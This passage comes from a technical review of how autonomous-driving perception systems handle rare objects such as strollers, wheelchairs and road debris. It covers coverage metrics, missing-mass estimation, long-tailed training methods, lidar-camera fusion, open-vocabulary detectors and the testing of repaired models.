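where |𝓛| and |𝓒| are the numbers of tags and categories. Extra examples of a common combination do not raise the figure, because each combination counts for at most *n*.

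The measures were tested on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories. The more than 200,000 scenarios gave full coverage for *n* = 10 but not for *n* = 100, because some combinations were scarce. Only 12 scenarios showed the car under study changing lanes in front of another vehicle while a third vehicle moved to the right. The recordings contain no pedestrians or debris, but this did not reduce the score because the tags, like the recordings, cover only cars and trucks.

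One Type II measure is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, the car had no other vehicle near it, or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the two broad categories "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would also give 100%, and that false detections of scenarios can inflate the score.

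Another of their measures is more useful for rare objects. It is the share of a chosen set of road users, such as all emergency vehicles in the data, that play a main part in at least one scenario. A team could calculate this share for wheelchair users. If the recordings contain 30 of them and only 12 appear in a scenario, the other 18 are in the raw data but not in the tests.

Labelling scenarios by hand is slow, so Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated it on 90,000 short scenes from the self-driving company Nuro. They trained a vision-language model on a small labelled set to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict, used it to label 80,000 more scenes, and trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce its labels. SCOUT takes about seven seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score across conflict types was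 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. A mostly automated tool produced the reference labels for both scores, so agreement with careful human labels could be lower.

Errors like these matter most in cells that are nearly empty. If a conflict type never occurs in 90,000 scenes but the model wrongly detects it in one scene per thousand, the team will count 90 examples of something it has never recorded. SCOUT also uses features that the car's perception software has computed. This makes it fast, but if that software has not learned to represent strollers, SCOUT may miss them too. Ideally, a coverage tool should not depend on the system under test, and people should check the scenes in any cell with few examples.

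There is little evidence so far that scenario coverage predicts performance. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) adapted the Type I measure to the training data of a model that plans a car's path. They described each scene by which of nine patterns it contained, such as approaching an intersection, and counted how often the same combination occurred in recordings from Singapore. They then multiplied this coverage by a factor that was lower for complex scenes, and compared the result with the model's errors in Boston. Errors were slightly smaller where the score was higher, but the correlations were only −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation. The nine patterns describe traffic crudely, and a finer description might do better. About 3% of the Singapore scenes and 2% of the Boston scenes matched none of the patterns, including one in which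 the car seemed to be in a parking lot.

### Estimating what is still unseen

All these measures need a list of conditions. The Good–Turing estimate asks how much is missing from the list, and it needs only the counts of what has already turned up. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to the statistician I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018) cites for the story. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appear exactly once among *n* observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is roughly

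$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 40 object types each appear exactly once in 100,000 independent observations, the estimated probability that the next object is of a type not yet seen is 40/100,000, or 1 in 2,500.

The reasoning is easy to follow if we remove observations one at a time, as *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) does. If the removed object's type does not appear among the other 99,999, that object would have been a discovery. This is true of exactly the 40 objects that are the only ones of their type. A future object should be about as likely to be a discovery as one picked at random from the data.

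The estimate is valid only if the observations are independent, future driving resembles past driving, and someone has noticed and correctly named every object. It therefore no longer applies once the fleet moves to a new city. It also omits objects that annotators have no way to label. If they work from a fixed list with no entry for mobility scooters, they will not count any.

Even when these assumptions hold, the estimate is least reliable when it is lowest. Chance alone could move the 40, and with it the estimate, by about a third in either direction. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the systematic error for independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is tiny here. But a small absolute error can still be large compared with a very small probability, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator keeps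 the relative error small for every possible distribution. If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the team should not conclude that no types remain unseen.

Driving data badly violate the assumption of independence. An object type that the fleet encountered only once can have 40 boxes in nuScenes, so it no longer counts as a type observed once. If every object in the example had 40 boxes, *f*<sub>1</sub> would fall from 40 to zero, and the estimated chance of encountering a new type would fall from 1 in 2,500 to zero.

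Pananjady and colleagues show how large this error can be. If each observation in a sequence repeats the previous one 99% of the time and is otherwise drawn from a million equally common types, only about 11 types have appeared after 1,000 observations. Nearly all types are still unseen, but the Good–Turing estimate is on average at most 1%. Their remedy is to check, for each observation, whether the same type occurs anywhere outside a certain window around it. The estimate is the share of observations for which it does not.

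For driving, the whole recording is a natural window. If one recording captures ten mobility scooters on a club outing and no other recording contains any, they count as ten discoveries, whereas the ordinary formula counts none. The window has to be long enough to contain all connected sightings. A lane closure that lasts a month appears in hundreds of recordings, so for that kind of object the team should leave out the whole location.

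The answer also depends on how finely the team defines a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from unseen types to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They first divided data from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, such as walking, then split these into 78 types by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The finer split increased the share of the same data belonging to types with few examples.

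With still finer types, they report that about 95% of use falls into types with fewer than five examples, the same figure they found for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take the match as a sign of a general property of machine learning, but it could just as well come from the choice of types, since splitting types further can raise the figure. Their calculation also uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, so it gives every unseen type a probability of zero and omits the quantity that Good–Turing was designed to estimate.

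Software testers also use the estimate to limit how likely an error is. A fuzzer is a program that feeds random inputs to other software to make it fail. If none of its inputs has caused an error yet, the first error will be a new discovery, so according to *STADS* the chance of a new discovery is an upper limit on the chance of an error. This limit does not hold for a detector's blind spots, because a detector can miss strollers even when the data already contain a thousand of them. Its chance of failing can therefore be far higher than its chance of meeting a new type.

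The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen types are or whether they are dangerous. Most may be harmless, like an unusual garden ornament. But *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many dangerous types and each is extremely rare, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford. In that case, the car needs a safe way to respond to objects it has never seen.

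### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage looks inside the network instead of at the road. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and for each input it outputs a number. The tester sets a threshold and counts the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that exceed the threshold at least once}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. In 2017, a testing tool called DeepXplore extended this approach to neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many later refinements. One divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

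The comparison with software is weak because a network's mistakes are not located in single neurons the way a program's bug is located in a line of code. High coverage is also too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and adds that unusual inputs can still cause errors after coverage has reached 100%. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that different test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about robustness.

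Researchers have tried to improve neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result and that neurons tend to vary together. It proposes a measure, NLC, based on the spread of outputs in each layer and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found basic problems with NLC, including that adding tests can lower the coverage. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

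NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that does not raise the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments, changing the order reduced NLC by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help guide programs that generate new tests.

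The newest evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs that merely contained noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new, whether or not they caused an error. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the inputs (in 26 of 33 setups) and with the balance of their categories (in 30). Ren and colleagues conclude that these measures can help to assess simple diversity but do little to reveal errors. They did not test detectors, but their results agree with the earlier work on image models.

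Rare objects give a further reason to distrust neuron coverage. A network that has never learned to recognize strollers has no neuron that responds specifically to them. Images of cars, adults and trees can activate all of its neurons, so coverage can reach 100% without a stroller in the test set.

### How full coverage can hide a blind spot

A grid of conditions at least contains the objects that somebody thought of, but full coverage of it can still hide a blind spot. Take an invented test on wheelchair users with four cells:

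| Light and side seen | Different people tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Day, front or side | 120 | 118 |
| Day, behind | 31 | 27 |
| Night, front or side | 22 | 19 |
| Night, behind | 1 | 0 |

Every cell has data, so coverage is 100%, and the detector finds 94% of the people. But the last cell contains only one person, whom the detector missed. One miss is not enough to establish a blind spot, and 100% coverage gives the team no reason to look for more examples. With a minimum of 30 people per cell, de Gelder's formula gives (30 + 30 + 22 + 1) / 120, or 69%, which shows that some cells have too little data. Coverage measures only what the team tested, so both coverage figures would be the same if the detector had missed all 174 people.

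A cell can also be too broad. If its only condition is "pedestrian at night", a thousand adults will fill it even if the data include no children. Splitting a bin in two and comparing the results can reveal this. If recall is 95% in one half and 60% in the other, and each half has enough objects to trust the difference, the bin should stay split. Knowledge of the system also helps in choosing dimensions and bins. For VerticalCAS, Stefani's group made the altitude bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. For a car, the number of lidar points on an object may be a better dimension than its distance.

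Splitting every bin does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the cells without adding any wheelchair users to the data. A team can use fine bins for objects high on its hazard list and coarse ones for the rest. It should settle on the bins before counting, since merging each empty cell with a non-empty neighbour raises coverage to 100% without any new tests.

A coverage percentage therefore needs some company in the report:

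- the dimensions and bins, with a reason for each, and every cell that the team removed
- the number of different objects in each cell, and of separate recordings they came from
- the detector's results in each cell, with their uncertainty
- the empty and nearly empty cells by name, starting with those highest on the hazard list
- the share of objects or scenes that fitted no category, with some examples
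- the estimated chance of meeting a new type, calculated by leaving out whole recordings.

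## Improving recognition of rare classes

A detector may miss strollers because its training data contains too few of them, because it scores them too low, or because the lidar returns too few points from them. Each cause needs a different remedy. Many remedies reduce accuracy on common classes, and because common objects are so numerous, even a small loss can outweigh a large gain on strollers.

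### Collecting and repeating examples

If the detector has trained on too few strollers, the obvious remedy is to search fleet logs for more or stage new recordings, then label the strollers and retrain. The new examples should show different strollers rather than more frames of the same ones.

Ma and colleagues combined an image detector with a lidar detector, and gave the image detector extra training data: labelled driving photographs from nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes. AP rose from 16.9 to 23.5 on the six Few classes and from 78.8 to 79.8 on the Many classes. Photographs need only 2D boxes, which cost much less to annotate than 3D boxes.

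Resampling changes how often training uses the existing examples. If class *c* has *n<sub>c</sub>* examples, the software can draw from it with a probability proportional to *n<sub>c</sub><sup>q</sup>*. Setting *q* = 1 keeps the original proportions, and *q* = 0 makes all classes equally common. nuScenes has about 194 adults for every stroller, and the compromise *q* = ½ reduces the ratio to about 14 to 1.

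According to Ma and colleagues, repeating scenes with rare objects and pasting copies of these objects into other scenes works well for bicycles and construction vehicles but does little for strollers and debris. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* that class-balanced sampling helps when the content of images is closely tied to their labels, but that uniform sampling otherwise works better. A street scene contains much besides a labelled stroller, so a network that trains on the same scene hundreds of times may learn features of the shopfront behind the stroller.

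### Weighting the loss

Training can also give each rare example more weight in the loss. With a weight of 1/*n<sub>c</sub>*, a wheelchair in nuScenes would count 414 times as much as an adult, so a few mislabelled wheelchairs could do a lot of damage. A method called class-balanced loss uses a milder weight, on the grounds that additional examples of a common class are increasingly redundant:

$$w_c = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_c}}$$

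With *β* = 0.9999, a wheelchair example counts about 20 times as much in the training loss as an adult example. However, a large network can often fit all its training examples almost perfectly, and once their losses are close to zero, these class weights have little effect.

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, whatever their class. On long-tailed data, this can lower accuracy even on the rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Focal loss lowered accuracy on the rare classes from 9.9% to 7.3% and on the common ones from 65.9% to 52.1%. Another method, LDAM-DRW, requires the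 network to separate rare classes by a wider margin and starts weighting the loss by class only late in training. It raised accuracy on the rare classes from the same 9.9% to 14.4% and lowered it on the common ones by only 0.4 points.

### Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax

If the detector recognises strollers but scores them too low, an engineer can correct the scores without any new images. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data, *π<sub>c</sub>*, from the raw score of that class, *ℓ<sub>c</sub>*:

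$$\ell'_c = \ell_c - \log \pi_c$$

In the earlier example, the common class had 1,000 training examples for each example of the rare class, and image evidence of 200 to 1 for the rare class gave it a probability of only 1/6. Subtracting log *π<sub>c</sub>* amounts to dividing each probability by the class's share and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$\frac{1/6}{1/1001} : \frac{5/6}{1000/1001} = 200 : 1, \qquad P'(\text{rare}\mid x)=\frac{200}{201}\approx 99.5\%$$

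The corrected probability depends only on the evidence in the image. But if the road has the same mix of objects as the training data, only one in six objects whose evidence favors the rare class by 200 to 1 belongs to that class. The uncorrected network labels all six as common and misses the rare one. Correction makes it label all six as rare, which finds the rare one but also produces five false alarms.

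The correction is worthwhile in this example if a miss does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. An engineer can also apply it partially by multiplying log *π<sub>c</sub>* by a number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.5 would give the rare class a probability of 86%.

Many detectors, including the version of CenterPoint that Ma and colleagues trained, score each class separately, so the probabilities need not add up to one. In these detectors, adding a constant to the raw stroller score has the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold for strollers. AP on strollers does not change, even if the car now detects twice as many strollers, because AP depends only on the order of the stroller boxes, which stays the same. To measure the benefit, a team has to compare recall and false alarms at the threshold the car uses.

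Balanced Softmax makes the correction during training. For an example of class *y*, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_c \pi_c\, e^{\ell_c}}$$

The loss already includes the shares *π<sub>c</sub>*, so the raw scores only have to account for the evidence in the image. After training, the software uses the raw scores without the shares, which in the example gives 200/201 directly.

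### Retraining the classifier

With Balanced Softmax, common classes still supply most of the training examples and so most of the updates to the classifier, the network's last layer. The earlier study by Kang and colleagues had already shown that retraining only this layer can recover much of the accuracy on rare classes. Terven and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called BS-cRT:

1. Train the whole network with Balanced Softmax on the long-tailed data.
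2. Freeze everything except the classifier.
3. Retrain the classifier on batches with eight images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes, keeping the same loss and the original class shares.

On two large datasets, retraining took 7% to 9% as long as the first stage, and the finished model runs no slower. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, averaged over three runs. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and rare ones have at most 20.

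| Method | All | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 37.3% | 65.9% | 36.2% | 9.9% |
| Cross-entropy, then classifier retraining | 39.6% | 64.7% | 39.3% | 14.8% |
| Balanced Softmax | 40.7% | 61.9% | 40.4% | 19.9% |
| BS-cRT | 41.1% | 57.2% | 41.0% | 25.1% |

BS-cRT was more accurate on rare classes than Balanced Softmax alone in every run on all four datasets. The drop in accuracy on common classes varied. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed collection of photographs, accuracy rose 6.9 points on rare classes (from 38.2% to 45.1%) but fell 9.1 points on common ones, and overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%. On Places-LT, a collection of scenes, accuracy rose 9.8 points on rare classes (from 18.6% to 28.4%) and fell 10.6 points on common ones, while overall accuracy rose slightly.

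The second stage seems to correct for class frequency twice. The batches already make all classes equally common, but the loss still contains the original class shares, so the best raw score for a class is the logarithm of its evidence minus log *π<sub>c</sub>*. In the two-class example, the ideal odds for the rare class would be 200,000 to 1 instead of 200 to 1. The frozen features and the limited range of the scores prevent odds this extreme, but on Places-LT the model was more accurate on rare classes than on common ones. Terven and colleagues did not test the second stage with a different loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the balanced batches and how much from the double correction.

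Some more complex methods have higher reported accuracy, including 52.2% on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, but they used different networks and training. BS-cRT is most useful as a first attempt because it takes little compute. These experiments used image classifiers, which do not have to locate objects in a street scene before classifying them, so the gains may not carry over to detectors.

### Combining lidar with an image detector

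Correcting the scores can't help much if the lidar returns only a few points from a stroller. Ma and colleagues therefore combined CenterPoint, which uses lidar, with Co-DINO, a detector for ordinary images. The two detectors train separately, and a short program merges their results:

1. It projects each 3D lidar box onto the camera image and matches it with an image box if the two overlap enough.
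2. If the labels of a matched pair differ, it keeps the 3D box but uses the image detector's label and score.
3. If the labels agree, it combines the two scores.
4. It multiplies the score of an unmatched lidar box by 0.4 and discards an unmatched image box.

For the third step, they first calibrate each detector's scores, because lidar detectors tend to be underconfident. They then assume that, for a given class, the two detectors' evidence is independent:

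$$P(c \mid \text{image, lidar}) \;\propto\; \frac{P(c \mid \text{image})\,P(c \mid \text{lidar})}{P(c)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a stroller, *P*(*c*), is 10%, the image detector gives 60%, and the lidar detector gives 30%. The combined probability is about 85%, higher than either score, because 30% is evidence for a stroller when the prior is 10%.

The next table compares the AP of the combined detector with two earlier models that learn from camera and lidar data together.

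| Class | CMT | DeepInteraction | CenterPoint + Co-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroller | 0.9 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Personal mobility device | 4.1 | 2.5 | 42.3 |
| Child | 4.7 | 6.0 | 32.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 6.9 | 1.5 | 28.0 |
| Police officer | 7.3 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Debris | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Adult | 87.7 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Car | 88.6 | 84.9 | 88.5 |

CMT performed unusually poorly on strollers, so DeepInteraction is the fairer comparison for that class. Even so, performance improves greatly on most rare classes and barely drops on the common ones. The combined detector averaged 29.2 on the six Few classes, slightly above the 27.6 of its strongest competitor, FOMO-3D, a recent detector that also targets rare classes.

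Most of the gain came from adding the image detector:

| Version | Many | Few |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint with broader labels | 77.1 | 4.3 |
| Co-DINO added | 78.8 | 16.9 |
| Extra training images for Co-DINO | 79.8 | 23.5 |
| Calibrated scores | 80.2 | 27.1 |
| Combined scores | 80.7 | 29.2 |

The gains from the last two steps are less certain. Ma and colleagues tuned the calibration and priors separately for each class on validation data, and also reported results on the nuScenes validation set. If they used the same recordings for both, some of the last 5.7 points could come from fitting the few rare objects in those recordings. The method also raised AP on the Few classes of Argoverse 2, from 30.2 with CenterPoint alone to 45.3.

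To find the remaining weakness, they replaced Co-DINO's output with the correct image boxes and labels. AP on the Few classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6, so CenterPoint had already located many of the rare objects, and the main limit was recognising them in the image. But classifying a cropped image of each lidar box lowered the overall mAP from 39.2 to 34.0, probably because the crops removed the objects' surroundings.

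Debris remains difficult to recognize, as expected for a class whose members have so little in common. Children are also difficult because, in an image, a child close to the camera can look like an adult farther away. The lidar distance could in principle resolve this ambiguity, but the method uses the image detector's label when the detectors disagree.

The method also performs poorly at long range on several classes. Within 30 metres, AP was 43.1 on emergency vehicles and 48.9 on personal mobility devices, but beyond 30 metres it was 0.2 and 0.0. A car that needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph has to recognise them from at least that far away. Because the program discards image boxes that have no lidar match, it also misses heavily occluded cars that Co-DINO had found.

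Processing took 360 milliseconds even with both detectors running in parallel on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 45 mph travels about seven metres in that time. The method also depends on accurate alignment between the sensors. Random errors of about one degree in the camera's angle lowered the overall mAP from 57.0 to 54.3.

A simpler version requires no training. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) checks CenterPoint's boxes against SAM3, a model that outlines everything in an image that matches a text prompt. A box keeps its score if an outline of the same class overlaps it. The score is multiplied by 0.85 if only outlines of other classes overlap the box, and by 0.6 if none do. This raised the mAP on the ten standard nuScenes classes from 59.6 to 63.0. But if SAM3 misses an unusual vehicle, a correct lidar box loses 40%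 of its score and may fall below the threshold.

### Open-vocabulary detectors

With an open-vocabulary detector, a team can add strollers as a class by typing "stroller". The label set is no longer fixed, but the detector may still recognise rare objects less reliably than common ones.

Deniz and Koçyiğit also used SAM3 as a standalone detector, without training it on nuScenes. With 13 prompts, it outlined and correctly named 84% of the objects within the benchmark's range. But when they used simple rules to turn the outlines and lidar points into 3D boxes, the mAP was only 29.8, half of CenterPoint's. Using CenterPoint's box positions and sizes instead raised it to 41.3, so imprecise boxes explain part of the shortfall. Wrong names and unreliable confidence scores contribute to the rest. The test included only the ten standard classes, so the 84% does not cover strollers or debris.

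In the fusion experiments, Ma and colleagues replaced Co-DINO with Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that they had also trained on driving images. AP fell from 29.2 to 26.0 on the Few classes and from 11.4 to 8.9 on debris. The open vocabulary therefore gave no advantage once both detectors had trained on these rare classes.

The standard test for rare categories outside driving is the rare-class score on LVIS, which is the mean AP over categories that appear in at most ten training images. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set threshold. Evaluators compute AP at thresholds from 50% to 95% and average the results.

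ExpAlign, the 2026 detector described earlier, scored 36.2 on a small validation set and 24.8 on the full one. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) report in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* that their model, Rex-Omni, matches or outperforms Grounding DINO on LVIS without having trained on LVIS. But its training data included nuImages and another driving dataset, so good results on similar road scenes would not show that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

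Performance also depends on the prompt's wording. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) tested four detectors on 30 LVIS categories, eight of them rare. They described each category in four equivalent ways, such as the plain name, the plural and "a photo of a" followed by the name. They recorded each category's AP with the best and the worst wording, requiring only 50% overlap, then averaged over categories.

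| Detector | Worst wording | Average wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 35.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 32.3 | 39.8 | 44.5 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 55.6 |
| OWLv2 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 73.8 |

These scores are not comparable with the usual LVIS scores, because the overlap requirement was lenient and the test searched for a category only in images that contained it. The differences between wordings are still informative. They average 30 points for Grounding DINO but only five for OWLv2, so a team can avoid much of the problem by choosing a detector that is less sensitive to wording. The difference can be far larger for a single category, and it reached 73 points for stepladders with YOLO-World-v2, although only five images contained a stepladder.

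Combining the boxes from all four wordings raised Grounding DINO's AP to 56.6 but lowered OWLv2's to 69.2. It also requires running the detector once per wording. Wording can also cause false alarms. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that the prompt "person" made SAM3 outline people on advertising billboards, so they switched to "pedestrian". A team should therefore choose its prompts on one set of images and test them unchanged on another, as with any other setting.

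Confidence scores are another difficulty. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that Grounding DINO gave small objects an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52 with the same type of prompt. Small objects are harder to detect, but that explains only part of the gap. Their scores were on average 38 percentage points below the share of boxes that were correct, compared with 21 points for large objects. Generic wording also lowered the scores. For the same large objects, the average fell from 0.40 with a specific prompt such as "a dog" to 0.19 with "an object".

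On LVIS, the link between size and score was strongest for rare categories, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for frequent ones. A distant stroller is both small and rare, so a single threshold for all objects is especially likely to discard it. Soon and Hsieh had to set the threshold at 0.13 to find half the small objects, while 0.48 was enough to find half the large ones. They also rescaled the scores by object size. In images with both small and large objects, the ten highest-scoring boxes then included 42% of the small objects, up from 35%, but AP for small and large objects combined fell from 50.0 to 47.6 because more false boxes ranked highly.

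Some objects are hard to describe in words. Rex-Omni also accepts a box drawn around an example and looks for other objects of the same kind in the image. Jiang and colleagues suggest this for rare or visually complex categories. It could speed up labelling, but nobody is available to draw the box while a car is driving. Overall, open-vocabulary detectors help more with objects missing from the label set than with objects that are hard to recognise.

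### Synthetic training images

Synthetic images can show objects that a fleet has hardly ever recorded. The simplest method, according to the review by Zhang and colleagues, is to paste real examples of rare classes onto images of common ones. This can show a stroller against new backgrounds, but the stroller's design stays the same. An image generator can also vary the design, if it draws the object correctly.

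The evidence that generated images help is mixed. In the published results that Terven and colleagues collected for CIFAR-100-LT, a method that generates images near the boundary between classes reached 30.1% on the rare classes, compared with 25.1% for BS-cRT. But a contrastive method reached 35.5% without an image generator, and all these methods used different training procedures, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the generated images. In the studies described earlier, classifiers trained on generated images could do very well on new images from the same generator and very badly on real ones.

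Terven and colleagues also tried adding artificial points to their classifier's features, between each example's class and its strongest competing class. Accuracy on the rare classes fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They think this happened because the strongest competing class was often a common one, so the artificial points lay close to common examples and pulled the rare class in the wrong direction. They did not use generated images in this experiment, but a team that asks a generator for borderline cases could run into the same problem. It is safer to add synthetic images to real ones in training, then use only real images to compare the model with one trained without the synthetic images.

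### Testing the repaired model

Whatever the remedy, the team has to test the repaired model on different strollers from new recordings, because it used the old ones to choose the remedy. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes another 299 strollers without a miss. If the detector improves on the old strollers but not on the new ones, it has probably memorised the old ones.

The team also has to check whether a repair lowers recall on the common classes. Suppose that one pedestrian in 400 uses a wheelchair, and that a repair raises recall on wheelchair users from 60% to 80% but lowers it on everyone else by 0.1 percentage points. Among 40,000 pedestrians, the new version finds 20 more wheelchair users but misses about 40 more of the other pedestrians. The team may still prefer the new version, since wheelchair users were much more likely to be missed, but it should consider the additional misses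 before deciding.

Such small losses are easier to detect if both versions process the same recordings and the team counts only the objects on which they differ. For example, among 20,000 people, the old version might find 30 whom the new one misses, while the new version finds 12 whom the old one missed. Overall recall falls by only 0.09 percentage points, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The team needs to count false alarms separately, on ordinary driving without strollers, because a test set full of strollers gives the detector few opportunities to report one wrongly.

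After a repair, the team should separately test objects that resemble the repaired class. For strollers, these include shopping carts, wheelchairs, walking frames, wheeled suitcases and the adults pushing the strollers. The team should check whether the detector still finds each of them and how often it now labels them "stroller". Ma and colleagues describe a failure in which the lidar detector labelled a police officer as an adult and the image detector changed the label to construction worker. This counts as an error in the AP of both classes, but it matters most if the officer is directing traffic, so the team should also rerun the planner with the new labels.

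## Responding to objects the system cannot name

The car will eventually encounter something outside its label set, such as a sofa that has fallen off a truck, no matter how many classes a team adds. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025). The car has to detect the object without being able to identify it, then respond in a way that is reasonably safe whatever it is.

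### Finding obstacles from geometry

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that something solid fills each one. A lidar return is evidence that the cell where the pulse bounced back is occupied and that the cells in front of it are empty. The software adds up this evidence over successive measurements *z*:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \log\frac{P(z_t \mid \text{occupied})}{P(z_t \mid \text{empty})}$$

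Here *L* is the logarithm of the odds that the cell is occupied. If the odds start at 1 to 9 and each return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, three independent returns raise the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. The software also estimates the road surface and treats anything solid that rises above it as an obstacle, whether or not it can identify the object.

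This method fails on flat debris because a plank five centimetres thick looks much like a bump in the road. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground from lidar data are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Thin objects can also fall between lidar beams. At 20 metres, beams 1.33 degrees apart vertically have gaps of about 46 centimetres between them. A two-centimetre chain across a car park entrance will probably hang in one of these gaps, and the pulses that pass just above and below it count as evidence of empty space. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) reports that even a bicycle at 20 metres returns only about as many points to a 128-beam roadside lidar as a car at 40 metres.

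Radar works better in fog and rain and measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but this speed is close to zero for someone walking straight across its line of sight. Radar also gets weak reflections from materials such as foam and dry wood. Some lidars now measure speed too. In *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset from one such lidar, objects 200 to 400 metres away return only 13 to 15 points each, and speed is often the best way to distinguish the moving ones from the background.

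*TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the self-driving company Waabi that combines cameras, lidar and radar. The system learns to predict which parts of the scene would block the car's path. Its training labels come mainly from the height of each lidar point above the nearby ground. Where that is uncertain, the labelling software uses depth and surface angles estimated from the camera image.

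The labelling method found 80% of the obstacle points in STU, a set of lidar recordings with objects such as chairs and buckets on real roads. Models that search for what a text prompt describes found at most 60%, even when the prompt named the exact object. The advantage was much smaller once TriO had trained on the labels, as it found 71% with the geometric labels and 69% with labels from the best text-prompted model.

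### Detecting objects of any class

A class-agnostic detector learns from camera images what objects in general look like and draws a box around each one without naming it. It relies on cues such as a closed outline or contrast with the background, so it has trouble with objects that blend into the road. Unlabelled objects in the training images are also a problem, because training treats them as background.

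*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether detectors can find objects they cannot name. It took 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets and labelled 5,937 objects in 34 classes, over 90% of them from classes that common driving benchmarks leave out. Each object blocked the car's path or was about to. Detectors were scored on average recall, the share of objects found, whatever label the detector gave them, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits.

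The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary driving images. Class-agnostic detection did not help. The first stage of a common detector, which proposes boxes for objects of any kind, scored 8.1% with 1,000 boxes per image, while RetinaNet, an ordinary detector trained on the same data, scored 11.9% with about 86 boxes.

Grouping nearby lidar points into objects worked better, finding 45% of large objects in the part of CODA taken from KITTI, while an ordinary camera detector found 8%. Li and colleagues first removed all points at ground level, partly to exclude tin cans and small branches. They also used the method to choose most of the scenes in CODA, so the dataset probably contains too few of the objects that lidar clustering misses.

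### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The system can also check whether an input differs from its training data. The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_c P(c \mid x)$$

If no class gets a high probability, the object is probably unfamiliar. This test fails when an unfamiliar object resembles a known class. Nekrasov and colleagues show their model labelling a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high confidence.

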